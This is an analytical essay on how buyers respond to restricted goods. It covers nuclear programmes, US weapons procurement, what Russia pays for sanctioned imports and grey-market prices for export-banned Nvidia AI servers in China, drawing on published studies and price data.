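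Kemp and Hymans disagree less than they seem to, because they counted different things. Kemp counted countries that got centrifuges to work, including rich ones that never set out to build a bomb. Hymans counted weapons projects, which since 1970 have mostly belonged to poorer states with weaker institutions. Kemp concedes that a state must know how to run a research programme, that Libya and possibly Iraq did not, and that technology controls can make such weaknesses worse. They still disagree about how many of the states that want a bomb can run such a programme. Controls and smugglers' prices matter most to the states that can't, since they have to buy what others can make and may still be unable to use it.

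### Where the comparison with computing power breaks down

The first few bombs are worth far more to a government than later ones, because a handful is enough to threaten an invader with unacceptable losses. Demand is therefore a step function, like that of the army that needed exactly 10,000 chips. A small arsenal can also cost relatively little. ICAN estimates that the United States spent $35.4 billion on nuclear weapons in 2019, 57 times as much as North Korea, yet North Korea's weapons probably do a good deal to deter an attack.

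The United States and the Soviet Union each built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, far more than deterrence seems to have required, partly because each was watching the other's total. Demand for AI compute is more like this arms race than like North Korea's programme. A state with half as many chips can still train a useful model, but more chips let it train better models, run more experiments or serve more users. On Epoch AI's seven-month doubling trend, a state with an eighth of the largest site's capacity is 21 months behind the leader in hardware.

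A government that restricts chips can therefore partly succeed, which is hard to do with bombs because a rival whose first bomb is delayed by two years still gets a bomb. Keeping a rival's computing power at an eighth of the leader's may preserve an advantage for as long as the restriction lasts. The value of that advantage depends on how the computing power is used. A drone guidance system may need only a certain amount, in which case an army would, as with bombs, have little use for more once it had enough.

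Chips also age much faster than nuclear material. Plutonium for weapons has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and a state that has built a small arsenal can maintain it for decades at a modest cost. If the largest AI site's computing power kept doubling every seven months for three years, it would have about 35 times as much as today. A state that matched it now and bought nothing more would then have less than 3% of its capacity. Pakistan and North Korea had to make one great effort and then maintain what they had built, but a state that wants to stay near the AI frontier has to repeat the effort every few years, at whatever price premium it faces each time.

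Kemp's argument depends on a 1960s machine that many countries can make, but no comparably simple design will produce a modern AI chip, although China is spending heavily to make its own. A state that can't make its own chips depends on what others will sell or smuggle, as Libya did with its centrifuges. Chips would be easier to use than Libya's centrifuges, because they arrive finished and the software to run them is widely available. Training a frontier model on them would still take a skilled team, and Hymans's warning about bullied scientists would probably apply to engineers too.

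The nuclear record also comes from an unusual group of governments. Hymans counts only 17 dedicated weapons projects, and many of the governments behind them feared for their survival or badly wanted prestige. Most countries never tried, so what the others paid is weak evidence of how an ordinary defence ministry responds to price. Governments may come to want AI as urgently as Pakistan wanted the bomb after India defeated it in 1971. Until they do, their spending on ordinary weapons is probably a better guide to how they will respond to the price of computing power.

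## Do armed forces buy less when weapons cost more?

In ordinary procurement, armed forces do buy less when weapons cost more, at least in the United States, which publishes more about its purchases than any other large military power. It bought about a quarter or less of the planned number in three of its most expensive programmes, a bomber, a fighter and a destroyer. Price was not the only reason, because the Air Force had designed the bomber and the fighter to fight the Soviet Union, which collapsed before either entered service.

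### A bomber, a fighter and a destroyer

The B-2 is a stealth bomber designed to carry nuclear weapons past Soviet radar. In February 1990 the Air Force planned to buy 133 of them and Congress had authorised six, according to *National Defense* (1990) by GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress. The estimated cost had reached $70.2 billion, or about $530 million a bomber. GAO's *B-2 Program Status and Current Issues* (1990) attributes the increase to an unfinished design, underestimated material costs and a stretched production schedule. Two months later, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney cut the plan to 75. In January 1992, a month after the Soviet Union dissolved, President George H. W. Bush stopped production at 20. The Air Force later converted a test aircraft into a twenty-first. The programme cost about $45 billion in the end, or $2.1 billion a bomber, according to GAO's *B-2 Bomber*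 (1996).

One more B-2 cost far less than that average. Dropping 112 bombers saved about $25 billion, or only $225 million each, because the government had to pay for the design and the factory however many it bought. GAO's *B-2 Costs* (1993) estimates that buying 15 aircraft instead of 20 would have saved $1.2 billion, or $240 million each, plus about $62 million a year in running costs. Congress had capped the cost of 20 bombers at $44 billion, so cutting the fleet by a quarter would have saved less than 3% of that and raised the average cost per aircraft from $2.2 billion to nearly $2.9 billion.

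The planned number of F-22 fighters fell over a longer period. The Air Force first planned to buy 750. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), which does research for Congress, the plan fell to 648 in 1991, 442 in late 1993 and 341 in 1997. The debate involved both tight budgets and a reduced threat. In 2000 the Defense Department expected to pay $61.9 billion for 341 aircraft, or $182 million each. By September 2006 it expected to pay $65.2 billion for 184, or $354 million each. The number had fallen by 46% and the average cost had almost doubled, but the total had risen by only 5%. The department called its F-22 policy "buy to budget". A university with a fixed grant would also buy less if prices rose.

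GAO's *Tactical Aircraft* (2006) reports that the Air Force had also added new requirements since 1986 and more than doubled the length of the schedule. The new requirements meant that some of the extra money paid for a better fighter. O'Rourke's *Air Force F-22 Fighter Program* (2009) reports that in 2009 the Obama administration proposed stopping at 187 F-22s and threatened to veto any bill that paid for more. Congress agreed, and the final average cost was $412 million per aircraft, according to Emamdjomeh's *Fewer planes, higher costs*.

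The Navy planned 32 Zumwalt destroyers, then 24, 16, seven and finally three. Breaking Defense's *Cuts To Zumwalt Destroyer Won’t Save Much* (2015) puts the cost of the three ships at almost $13 billion, including about $9 billion for research and development. The Navy's budget figures put construction alone at roughly $13 billion, so the total with research and development was more than $20 billion, or about $7 billion a ship.

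The Navy kept buying destroyers, though. It concluded from a study that an improved version of its older Arleigh Burke class, with a new radar, was the most cost-effective ship for defending the fleet against aircraft and missiles. It had stopped buying Arleigh Burkes after 2005, and it started again in 2010. The 2019 budget request brought the class to 82 ships (O'Rourke, 2018, *Navy DDG-51 and DDG-1000 Destroyer Programs*).

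| Programme | First plan | Final number | Earlier cost per unit | Final cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-2 bomber | 133 | 21 | $530 million (1990) | $2.1 billion |
| F-22 fighter | 750 | 187 | $182 million (2000) | $412 million |
| Zumwalt destroyer | 32 | 3 | – | about $7 billion |

### The death spiral

Breaking Defense calls the Zumwalt's history "a classic death spiral". In such a spiral, a weapon costs more than expected, so the government orders fewer. The same design and factory costs are then spread over fewer units, and workers get less practice, so each unit costs even more. Legislators respond to the higher price by cutting the order again. Stretching out production to save money in the short term raises the cost further, and in 1990 GAO expected limited funding to affect the B-2 in this way.

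How far the spiral goes depends on how strongly the buyer reacts to price and how strongly unit cost reacts to the size of the order:

total cut = first cut ÷ (1 − e × a)

Here e is the size of the buyer's price elasticity, and a is the percentage rise in unit cost when the order shrinks by 1%. The best data on both come from *How Elastic Is the Government's Demand for Weapons?* (Lichtenberg, 1989), which covers 84 major American weapons. In that study, a was typically between 0.2 and 0.3, and e was about 0.55. With these values, a 10% rise in cost first cuts the order by 5.5%. That raises the unit cost by a further 1.4% or so, which cuts the order again by less than 1%. The cuts keep getting smaller and total about 6.4%. This spiral is very mild, and it would go on without end only if e were about four or more.

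Orders fall much further if legislators react to an average cost that includes money already spent on research. As the B-2 order fell from 133 planes to 21, that average rose by about 0.75% for each 1% cut from the order. With a fixed budget, e is 1, and the formula gives a total cut about four times as large as the first one. Reacting this way is a mistake, since the research money is gone whatever Congress decides, but it is an easy one to make when newspapers report that a bomber costs $2 billion.

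Armed forces also end up with fewer weapons at a higher average cost when they cut an order because the threat has changed, but in those cases the smaller order causes the higher cost. In February 2010 the Navy had to notify Congress that the Zumwalt had breached the legal limits on growth in unit cost, and the official reason was the cut to three ships, not the programme's performance.

Of the three, the B-2 is the clearest case of cuts driven by a changed threat, because its deepest cut came straight after the Soviet collapse. Yet Cheney had already cut it to 75 aircraft while the Soviet Union still existed, in a year of falling defence budgets and rising cost estimates. The F-22's early cuts followed the end of the Cold War, but the fall from 341 to 184 came much later and kept the total cost about the same, which suggests that cost mattered most. The Zumwalt's cost made the Arleigh Burke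 attractive, though the Navy had also become more worried about missiles and less interested in shelling coasts, the Zumwalt's main job.

### Estimates of elasticity

Direct estimates of how military buyers respond to price are rare. Most statistical studies of defence spending explain it by a country's income, enemies and allies, because few governments publish a separate price index for weapons. Lichtenberg instead used the Pentagon's reports to Congress on each major programme. For each weapon, he compared the change in estimated cost with the change in planned quantity since full-scale development began. He excluded cost changes that came from ordering more or fewer units or from paying for improvements.

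| Cost changes used | Elasticity | Share of the order left if the price triples |
|---|---|---|
| All, every programme compared | about −0.2 | 80% |
| All, compared with programmes begun the same year | −0.55 | 55% |
| Only those from errors in the first estimate | −0.33 | 69% |
| Only those from schedule changes | −1.2 | 26% |

The main estimate, −0.55, implies that the Pentagon's demand is inelastic, but its margin of error is wide, from about −0.1 to −1. The first and third estimates are not statistically distinguishable from zero. The last column is also uncertain because it extrapolates to a tripling of costs, and most cost changes in the sample were much smaller.

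Schedule changes account for nearly all of the effect, which is puzzling. Lichtenberg thinks long delays may reveal serious technical problems, which would deter buyers more than higher costs do. He cites an older study by Peck and Scherer of 12 weapons, in which actual costs were 3.2 times the original estimates and development took 1.36 times as long as estimated, while performance usually met or exceeded what was promised. Officials seemed to care most about performance and least about cost.

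Another explanation is that when a threat fades, the Pentagon both orders fewer weapons and stretches out production, so neither change causes the other. Lichtenberg replies that, according to defence officials, stretching out a programme is usually unrelated to its final size and can help preserve it. He also re-estimated the effect using only the part of the schedule costs that moved with errors in the original estimates, which a change in threat is unlikely to cause, and got −1.3. This weakens the alternative explanation, but those errors explain only some of the delays.

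The sample probably makes the Pentagon look less sensitive to price than it was. It leaves out cancelled programmes, and Lichtenberg excluded a small nuclear missile as an outlier after its planned number had fallen from 645 to 3. The sample also dates from the Reagan build-up, when the average order grew by 26%. The −0.55 estimate is reasonable for the United States in the 1980s, but it is much weaker evidence about China today, for which nobody outside the government has comparable data.

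### The first chips

American armed forces and the space agency came much closer to ignoring price when they bought the first integrated circuits, early chips that put several transistors on one piece of silicon. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988) reports that the federal government bought every integrated circuit American companies sold in 1962, about $4 million worth. Its share was 94% in 1963 and 72% in 1965.

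Computer chips were very expensive at first. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which designed the computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon, paid $1,000 per chip in its first order and $15 per chip in 1963. The Apollo computers used 200,000 chips in all, at $20 to $30 each, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*. Each computer contained about 4,000, so its chips alone cost at least $80,000. The Air Force's Minuteman II nuclear missile had overtaken Apollo as the largest user by 1965, when its contractor bought $16 million worth of chips, according to Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965). That was a fifth of the American market.

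Most civilian buyers avoided integrated circuits. IBM, then the chip makers' largest private customer, decided against using them in its new 360 computers. But each pound of payload on a rocket can require a ton of fuel, so a lighter guidance computer was very valuable. Reliability also mattered. Slomovic cites a 1952 study that found 60% of the Navy's electronic equipment was not working satisfactorily because of faulty vacuum tubes, the parts that transistors replaced.

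The chips were also a small part of a missile's cost, so tripling their price would have made each missile only slightly more expensive and given the Air Force little reason to order fewer. Economists have long noted that demand for a component tends to be inelastic when it makes up a small share of the final product's cost and has no substitute. The Air Force could therefore be almost indifferent to the price of a chip, even though it cut its F-22 order by half.

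Prices then fell quickly. Each doubling of total output cut production costs by 20% to 30%, according to Mowery's *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (2011). By late 1964 suppliers were quoting about $3 for a simple circuit in large lots, which made it cheaper to use in a commercial computer than the same circuit built from separate parts. The government's share of purchases fell to 37% in 1968 and 10% in 1978. Its spending still rose from $4 million in 1962 to $115 million in 1968, so it was buying far more chips once prices had fallen. Some of that growth came from new missile programmes, but the government had bought only what it most needed at the early prices.

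### Special chips today

Once civilians were buying most of the chips, the armed forces struggled to get the ones they wanted, even when they had the money. Slomovic explains that they needed chips that could survive extreme temperatures and radiation, and needed the same models to remain available for as long as a weapon stayed in service. Their orders were also small and unpredictable. The Pentagon started its own chip programme in 1979, and its cost grew from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. Intel refused to take part. By 1988 only one aircraft was receiving the new chips, partly because they cost more than older ones and partly because managers did not want to risk untried technology.

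Armed forces still pay much more for specialised chips. In the late 1950s they paid about twice as much as private customers for semiconductor devices, partly for higher quality. The premium can now be far larger. The RAD750, a radiation-hardened version of the processor in Apple's 1998 iMac, reportedly costs $200,000 or more on a finished circuit board, while the ordinary processor cost a few hundred dollars at most. The two prices aren't strictly comparable, but even a large correction would leave a premium of many thousands of per cent. Buyers accept the premium because a satellite costs hundreds of millions of dollars and nobody can repair it in orbit.

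The premium for chips from factories that the Pentagon has vetted against tampering and theft is harder to measure. Since 2004 it has paid some suppliers for guaranteed access to their production lines as well as for chips, so the price per chip leaves out part of the cost.

### Which kind of purchase is a cluster?

Armed forces will pay very high prices for small quantities of something that has no substitute, especially when it goes into a much more expensive machine. When a large purchase has to fit within a fixed budget, they buy fewer units as prices rise. Chips for satellites and drone guidance systems are the first kind of purchase, and the few hundred AI chips that a defence laboratory might need for a secret project probably are too.

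A frontier cluster is closer to the F-22. The $3.2 billion for 100,000 H100s competes with ships and aircraft for the same money. The cluster is the whole purchase, so tripling the price triples the bill. An army can also order fewer chips or use imperfect substitutes, such as rented computing power or a commercial model, much as the Navy went back to the Arleigh Burke.

However, a smaller order does less harm to a cluster than to a fleet of fighters. On Lichtenberg's main estimate, an army that wanted 100,000 H100s would buy about 55,000 if the price tripled, and would spend about $5.2 billion. Those chips could still do a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but it would take about twelve weeks instead of seven. The smaller order also would not cause much of a death spiral, because the buyer does not pay for designing the chip, and the price per chip stays about the same when it buys half as many.

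Higher prices would therefore probably mean that a defence ministry buys a smaller cluster and gets its model later, unless the price rose so far that it could not afford even a small cluster. The American record comes from a rich country whose survival was not at stake and whose suppliers were eager to sell. A government at war that is buying from countries trying to cut it off may accept much higher prices.

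## What has Russia paid for sanctioned goods, and how much did it get?

Russia has been in roughly that position since it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The United States, the European Union, Japan and others banned exports of goods that its arms industry needs. China, India, Turkey and most other emerging economies did not join them, so Russia could still buy there, from sellers who knew it had few alternatives. As a result, it has paid much higher prices for controlled goods. It has also spent less in total on the most important ones, which suggests that higher prices led it to buy less, that sellers did not fill all its orders, or both.

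The sanctioning countries keep a common list of 50 types of goods that matter most to Russian weapons production. Integrated circuits come first, because Russia can barely make its own and few other countries make them. The list also covers radio and navigation equipment, bearings, optical parts, machines for making and testing electronics, and computer-controlled machine tools. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, so researchers mostly add up the sales to Russia that other countries report.

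### How much prices rose

The best-known estimate comes from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies. *From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025) used detailed data on other countries' exports to Russia. It found that prices of controlled goods shipped from China to Russia rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, according to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*. Prices of similar goods that China sold to other countries rose by 9%. The 87% is a median, so prices rose by more than that for half the products, as Ma (2025) explains in *Despite their ‘no limits’ friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup*.

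Customs records don't list prices, so economists estimate them by dividing the value of the goods in a category by their quantity. An earlier BOFIT study, *Latest developments in Russian imports of sanctioned technology products* (Simola 2023), warns that the quantity is usually in kilograms, a poor unit for machinery, and that one category can cover different goods. If an arms factory ordered precision bearings in place of the cheap ones a washing machine maker had ordered, the calculated price would rise even though no seller had raised a price.

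Korhonen and Simola compared the prices of controlled and uncontrolled goods before and after the invasion, to account for costs that affect all trade with Russia. For China and Turkey, they also compared prices on sales to Russia with prices on sales elsewhere, to account for worldwide inflation. Neither comparison accounts for changes in the quality of what Russian buyers ordered. Simola's earlier study partly checked for this by dropping products for which Russia and other countries had already paid very different prices in 2021, and the median price rise for Chinese goods stayed at 78%.

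| Goods sold to Russia | Period | Price rise for Russia | Price rise in the comparison group | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled goods from China | 2021 to 2024 | 87% | 9% (China's other customers) | Korhonen and Simola |
| Controlled goods from 14 countries | 2021 to 2024 | 75% | None (other goods sold to Russia) | Korhonen and Simola |
| 34 military and dual-use goods from China | First half of 2021 to first half of 2023 | 78% | 12% (China's other customers) | Simola |
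| 82 military and dual-use goods from Turkey | First half of 2021 to first half of 2023 | 80% | 19% (Turkey's other customers) | Simola |

The price for Russia rose by about 72% relative to what China's other customers paid (1.87 ÷ 1.09). Other methods give somewhat smaller numbers. Korhonen and Simola found that Turkish prices for controlled goods sold to Russia rose 25% to 55% more than prices for Turkey's other exports. Simola (2026) reviews the research in *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia*, puts the extra increase at 40% to 60% for Chinese goods, and reports that prices of goods from Central Asia doubled. The effect seems to have grown over time, possibly because stricter enforcement let the remaining sellers charge more.

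Some countries also raised their prices to Russia for goods that no country had sanctioned, so part of the increase is the cost of trading with Russia at all. *Trading around Geopolitics* (Corsetti, Demir and Javorcik, 2026) finds that many Turkish exporters, who risked their reputations and might not get paid, left the Russian market. Those willing to fill the gap sold much more, charged higher prices, and increasingly asked for cash in advance and invoiced in Turkish lira.

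The French research institute CEPII separated what sellers charged from what delivery cost. Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), in *Working Around Sanctions*, compared prices for the same product from the same country across destinations, using over 11 million observations up to June 2024. For high-priority goods from countries that had not imposed sanctions, the price on arrival in Russia rose by 122% relative to other destinations. They attribute most of the rise in Russia's import prices to wider profit margins. That is a fair reading of Russian imports as a whole, but their own estimates for high-priority goods show something different. Sellers' prices for these goods rose by about 45%, while the ratio of the delivered price to the seller's price rose by 53%:

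1.45 × 1.53 = 2.22

Slightly more than half of the increase came between the exporter's port and the Russian border. Some of it paid for longer routes and more expensive insurance, and some may have gone to middlemen. Some may also reflect false declarations, because the calculation compares one country's customs records with another's.

### Price rises and premiums

The 87% that Ma's headline calls a markup is the rise in Russia's price over time. A markup, or premium, is how much more Russia pays than other buyers at the same moment. The difference matters if Russia already paid more before the war. If China sold a component to everyone for $10 in 2021, the rises that BOFIT found would bring the price to $18.70 for Russia and $10.90 for other customers, a premium of 72%. If Russia had instead paid $20 in 2021 while others paid $10, the same 87% rise would bring its price to $37.40, a premium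 of 243%.

Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) of the KSE Institute, the research arm of the Kyiv School of Economics, measured the premium directly in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*. For each of the 50 listed goods, they divided the price per item that Russia paid each month by the price other importers paid, then averaged the results, giving more weight to goods sold in larger numbers. To limit the effect of outliers, they capped prices at the 90th percentile of global prices, which could hide part of the premium if Russia did pay some of the world's highest prices. They make no claim about causes or statistical significance, and warn that the results depend heavily on methodological choices like these.

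In 2025, Russia paid China about four times what China's other customers paid, a premium of about 300%. It already paid some premium in 2021, perhaps because its factories wanted better versions or ordered too little to get a discount. The premium doubled in 2023, when China began shipping much larger amounts, and kept rising as Russia grew more dependent on Chinese suppliers. BOFIT's figure of a 72% relative rise is compatible with a 300% premium if Russia was paying about 2.3 times as much as others in 2021. The match is only rough, because the studies cover different goods and years.

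Risinger and Hilgenstock found a much smaller premium when they compared what Russia paid all its suppliers with the world price. It stayed below 50% for most of the war and appears to have declined recently. The two premiums can differ this much partly because Chinese goods are often cheap. For example, if China's other customers pay $10 for a part, the world average is $30, and Russia pays China $40, then Russia's premium is 300% over China's other customers but only 33% over the world average. Russia also got better terms from its non-Chinese suppliers in the two most valuable groups of goods, paying less than the world price for radio and navigation equipment and hardly more than the world price for electronic parts such as static converters.

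Emlinger and Lefebvre estimate that in 2021 Russia's imports from the countries that later imposed sanctions cost 78% more than the same categories of goods from elsewhere. If Chinese prices then rose by 87%, Russia now pays about as much for Chinese goods as it once paid for Western ones (1.87 ÷ 1.78 = 1.05). This comparison is closer to Russia's extra cost than the premium over what China's other customers pay, which shows how much bargaining power Chinese sellers have. But it leaves out quality, and Russian firms surveyed by researchers often rated the replacements as worse, according to Simola.

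### The ball-bearing calculation

Ball bearings seem to offer a simple way to estimate how much Russia cares about price. Between 2021 and 2024, the value of China's ball-bearing exports to Russia rose by 76% while the quantity fell by 13%. The price per unit therefore doubled:

1.76 ÷ 0.87 = 2.02

Quantity fell 13% while price rose 102%, which gives an elasticity of −0.13. Dividing each change by the average of its starting and final values gives −0.2. The imaginary ministry that still bought 80% of its chips when their price tripled has the same elasticity, so on this evidence Russia would respond to price about as weakly.

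This estimate is unreliable because the price was not the only thing that changed. Russia's arms factories were expanding and Western bearing makers had left the market, so Russian buyers would have wanted more Chinese bearings even at the old price. If they would have wanted 50% more, the higher price cut their purchases from 150 to 87, not from 100 to 87, and the elasticity is about −0.8. If they would have wanted twice as many, it is about −1.2, which would make Russia more sensitive to price than the Pentagon was in Lichtenberg's main estimate.

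The error can also be in the opposite direction. Some Chinese firms may have turned down Russian orders because they feared American sanctions, or their banks may have refused the payments. If Russian factories would still have bought 100 units at the doubled price but sellers shipped only 87, the increase had no effect on how much Russia wanted to buy.

The figures also cover only Chinese bearings. Malaysia supplied nearly half of Russia's imported ball bearings in the first half of 2023, according to Simola, so a Russian factory that bought fewer from China may have been buying more elsewhere. The price China charged Russia for tapered roller bearings, another type on the list, had nearly quadrupled by 2024. Emlinger and Lefebvre show that Russia was spending more on them than before the war, but because the price had risen so much, it may not have been getting more bearings.

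The same method gives meaningless results for other goods. In Simola's sample of 34 Chinese products, the median price rose by 78% and the median quantity by 70%, an elasticity of about +0.9. Russian factories wanted more parts because of the war and the loss of their old suppliers, not because prices had risen. Korhonen and Simola conclude from the price rises that sanctions have limited Russia's access to controlled goods. They may well be right, but higher demand also raises prices, so the conclusion has to rest on what Russia received.

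### How much Russia received

The total value of Russia's imports of the 50 listed goods fell by more than half for an extended period and has not recovered to its pre-war level, according to Risinger and Hilgenstock. Direct sales from the sanctioning countries, which had supplied more than half of these imports, almost disappeared. China's share rose from 25–30% to more than 75%.

Suppose the average price of these goods rose by 50% and sellers filled every order. Russia would have spent 50% more if it bought the same amount regardless of price, and 38% more if its price elasticity of demand was −0.2. For higher prices alone to halve its spending, Russia would have had to cut its purchases by two thirds, which implies an elasticity of −2.7. That is more than twice Lichtenberg's highest estimate for the Pentagon, and Russia was using these goods to fight a war. It is much more likely that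 supply was limited and Russia could not buy all it wanted.

Switching to cheaper substitutes probably explains little of the fall in spending. If Western goods cost 78% more than others, a buyer that switched completely would save 44% without buying any less, but the rise in Chinese prices would have cancelled that saving.

Sales to Russia from some countries sometimes fell sharply. In 2023, Russia bought $1 million to $10 million a month of electronic parts, navigation equipment and cameras from India. The first edition of the *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) shows these monthly purchases reaching $137 million in August 2024 and falling to $7 million in September. In July, the US Treasury had reportedly warned Indian banks about payments for sensitive goods, and a US order of December 2023 had allowed it to punish foreign banks that helped Russia's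 arms industry. India and Russia may also have been trying to balance their trade, but Russia's need for the goods had hardly changed within a month. Malaysia's monthly sales of bearings and other mechanical parts peaked at $20 million in August 2024 and were below $1 million for most of 2025.

In both cases Russia presumably still had the money, but it sometimes had difficulty making payments. EconPol (2024), a European network of economists, found that trouble making payments to third countries had held back Russian imports despite strong demand at home. Offering a higher price does not help if the seller's bank refuses the transfer.

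Machine tools are the only group of listed goods whose imports grew. Russia used to buy nearly all its computer-controlled machines from the sanctioning countries. It now buys them from China, apparently from Chinese makers, at a premium of nearly 300%. The import figures are in dollars, so the number of machines probably grew less than the spending.

China's premium on chips was among the smallest, yet Russia had great trouble replacing its old supplies. Before the war most came from the Netherlands, at around $20 million a month, rising to $63 million in December 2021, apparently because Russia was stockpiling. Hong Kong then became the main source, but its reported sales barely matched what Dutch exporters alone had sold. Russia paid a very high premium on machine tools but could still get them in quantity, so judging the controls by price would wrongly suggest that they worked better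 for machine tools than for chips.

A senior Western official quoted by Ukrinform said it would be better to cut off Russia's arms industry, but that Chinese firms "fleecing the Russians" was a pretty good outcome. Overcharging of this kind serves Schelling's aim of draining a rival's budget. That description fits machine tools, because Russia spent more on each machine and more in total. It fits the 50 goods as a group less well, because Russia's spending on them fell. That left it with more money for other things, though it had to do without some of the goods. Emlinger and Lefebvre find that spending rose on the much wider set of 2,067 products under some kind of export ban. That set includes road tractors. China's sales of them to Russia were 250 times as high by value in the first half of 2023 as two years earlier.

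Emlinger and Lefebvre also offer the strongest evidence that Russia got the goods it wanted. They compared import volumes in 2021 and 2023 and concluded that other countries had fully replaced the lost supplies of 73% of high-priority products and 37% of all sanctioned products. EconPol, which examined quantities as well as values, found that Russia had turned to lower-quality suppliers in countries like China, Turkey and Kazakhstan.

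The replacement rates contradict KSE's findings less than they seem to. Emlinger and Lefebvre count every product equally, so a navigation device that Russia bought for a few million dollars counts as much as all its processors. They measure tonnes or units, while KSE's headline figure is in dollars. They also had access to some of Russia's own customs declarations, which record trade that exporters don't report. Russia probably got about as many bearings and simple components as before, but fewer advanced chips. In Simola's 2023 study, Russia had replaced less than half of its lost processor imports by value.

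### Goods missing from the records

All these totals leave out unreported trade. The United Arab Emirates publishes no product-level trade statistics, and an earlier KSE investigation found that it supplied about 5% of Russia's imports of the listed goods in 2023. Kazakhstan's figures end in February 2024, and Thailand's end in February 2025, Thailand's highest month on record. Risinger and colleagues say their method almost certainly undercounts.

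Smugglers have other ways to keep goods out of the statistics. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) describes exporters who declare a shipment for a country on the far side of Russia, then leave the goods in Russia. The exporter's figures show a sale to the declared country, which never records the import. Other traders probably declare banned goods as similar products that remain legal.

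If Russia's reported imports of the listed goods as a group have halved, unreported imports would have to equal reported ones for it to be getting as much as it used to. Simola calculated an upper limit for one well-known route, through Central Asia and the Caucasus. EU exports of high-priority goods to those regions rose by 145% between the first halves of 2021 and 2023. Even if all of those goods had gone on to Russia, the EU would still have been supplying it with 76% less than before.

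No one can do the same calculation for Hong Kong or mainland China, because they buy so much from the sanctioning countries that the quantities Russia needs would not show up in the totals. Before the war, Russia took a nearly negligible share of the sanctioning countries' exports of the listed goods, so diverting a tiny fraction of legitimate trade could supply much of what it used to buy. The uncertainty is greatest for chips. Russian customs data show much larger semiconductor imports than exporters report, and Simola cites an estimate that 55% of the semiconductors Russia bought from China were made elsewhere.

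Western parts still reach Russia's arms industry, and Ukrainian authorities regularly find them in Russian weapons. KSE Institute (2026) identifies Swedish compressors at a Smolensk factory that produces Kh-59 missiles and drones, and Swedish measuring machines used to produce cruise missile engines. These discoveries show that the controls have not cut Russia off, but they reveal little about quantities, because investigators see only the goods that arrived. Russia may also have bought some of the machines before 2022, since factory machines last for years. A missile contains so few chips that a small supply could keep a production line going.

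*Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) combines Russian customs records with company accounts, railway shipments and state contracts. It finds that Russia's imports of banned goods from the countries that had banned them fell by 55%. Those countries reported that their direct sales of high-priority goods to Russia had fallen by 96% by early 2023. The gap probably means that many Western goods kept arriving by other routes, although the paper also covers many less sensitive products, which were under looser controls.

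According to Simola's review, Egorov and colleagues also found that revenues and profits fell significantly at Russian firms that relied on imported inputs, most of all in science and technology. Some of these may be civilian firms that arms makers outbid for those inputs.

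## What do buyers in China pay for restricted AI chips, and how many do they get?

By late 2026, buyers in China were probably paying an even larger premium for Nvidia's best AI chips than Russia pays for controlled Chinese goods. The US government bars Nvidia from selling its newest chips to anyone in China, so they reach the country only through the grey market, the trade in genuine goods outside the maker's authorised channels. Reselling them inside China is legal (Epoch AI, *Diversion and resale*, 2026), so sellers quote prices fairly openly and state universities publish what they pay. Nobody has an exact count of the chips that arrive, but several researchers have estimated the number.

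### The price of a B300 server

The B300 is a Blackwell chip that Nvidia and its partners began shipping in September 2025. Traders usually quote a price for a server with eight of them. Reuters reported that a B300 server in China cost about 7 million yuan, or $1 million, in April 2026, up from about 4 million yuan in late 2025. By June the price had passed 8 million yuan, according to Financial Times figures in Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*.

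The price then rose faster. *倒卖B300*, in the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), reports more than 15 million yuan in September and more than 17 million on 10 October. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, puts the price at $2.8 million in early November. 方 (2026), in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, cites a South China Morning Post report that it had reached $3 million by the end of that month. The price had risen more than fivefold in about a year.

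| Date | Price in China | Premium over $400,000 | Premium over Reuters' US price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan ($570,000) | 40% | 15% | Reuters |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | 150% | 80% | Reuters |
| June 2026 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | 175% | 100% | Tom's Hardware |
| September 2026 | Over 15 million yuan ($2.1 million) | 425% | 280% | Caijing |
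| 10 October 2026 | Over 17 million yuan ($2.4 million) | 500% | 340% | Caijing |
| Early November 2026 | $2.8 million | 600% | 410% | Downing |
| Late November 2026 | $3 million | 650% | 450% | 方 |

The table has two premiums because reports disagree about what the server costs in the United States. The Financial Times used a retail price of nearly $400,000 for Nvidia's own version. Reuters gave about $500,000 for late 2025 and $550,000 for April 2026, and the last column uses the April figure for every later date. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports asking prices of up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price, which would therefore be $570,000 to $680,000. The highest American figure in press reports is about $1.2 million, perhaps because a memory shortage has made servers more expensive everywhere. At a Chinese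 price of $3 million, the premium ranges from 150% to 650% across these American prices, and from 340% to 450% for those between $550,000 and $680,000.

Buyers in China also get less for their money than American customers do, because Nvidia supports the machines Americans buy but refuses to service or repair restricted products.

Older and weaker hardware also became more expensive. Servers built on the A100, a chip from 2020, rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 in June, according to the Financial Times figures. A Blackwell workstation card that cost 50,000 yuan at the start of the year reached 130,000.

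Prices rose partly because supply fell. Washington tightened enforcement at the end of 2025, and in March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, a server maker, over an alleged scheme to divert $2.5 billion of servers to Chinese buyers. Taiwan and Malaysia also opened investigations. Reuters' sources said prices rose most sharply in this period. Meanwhile, Beijing was blocking the H200s that Washington had agreed to license, which sent more buyers to the grey market.

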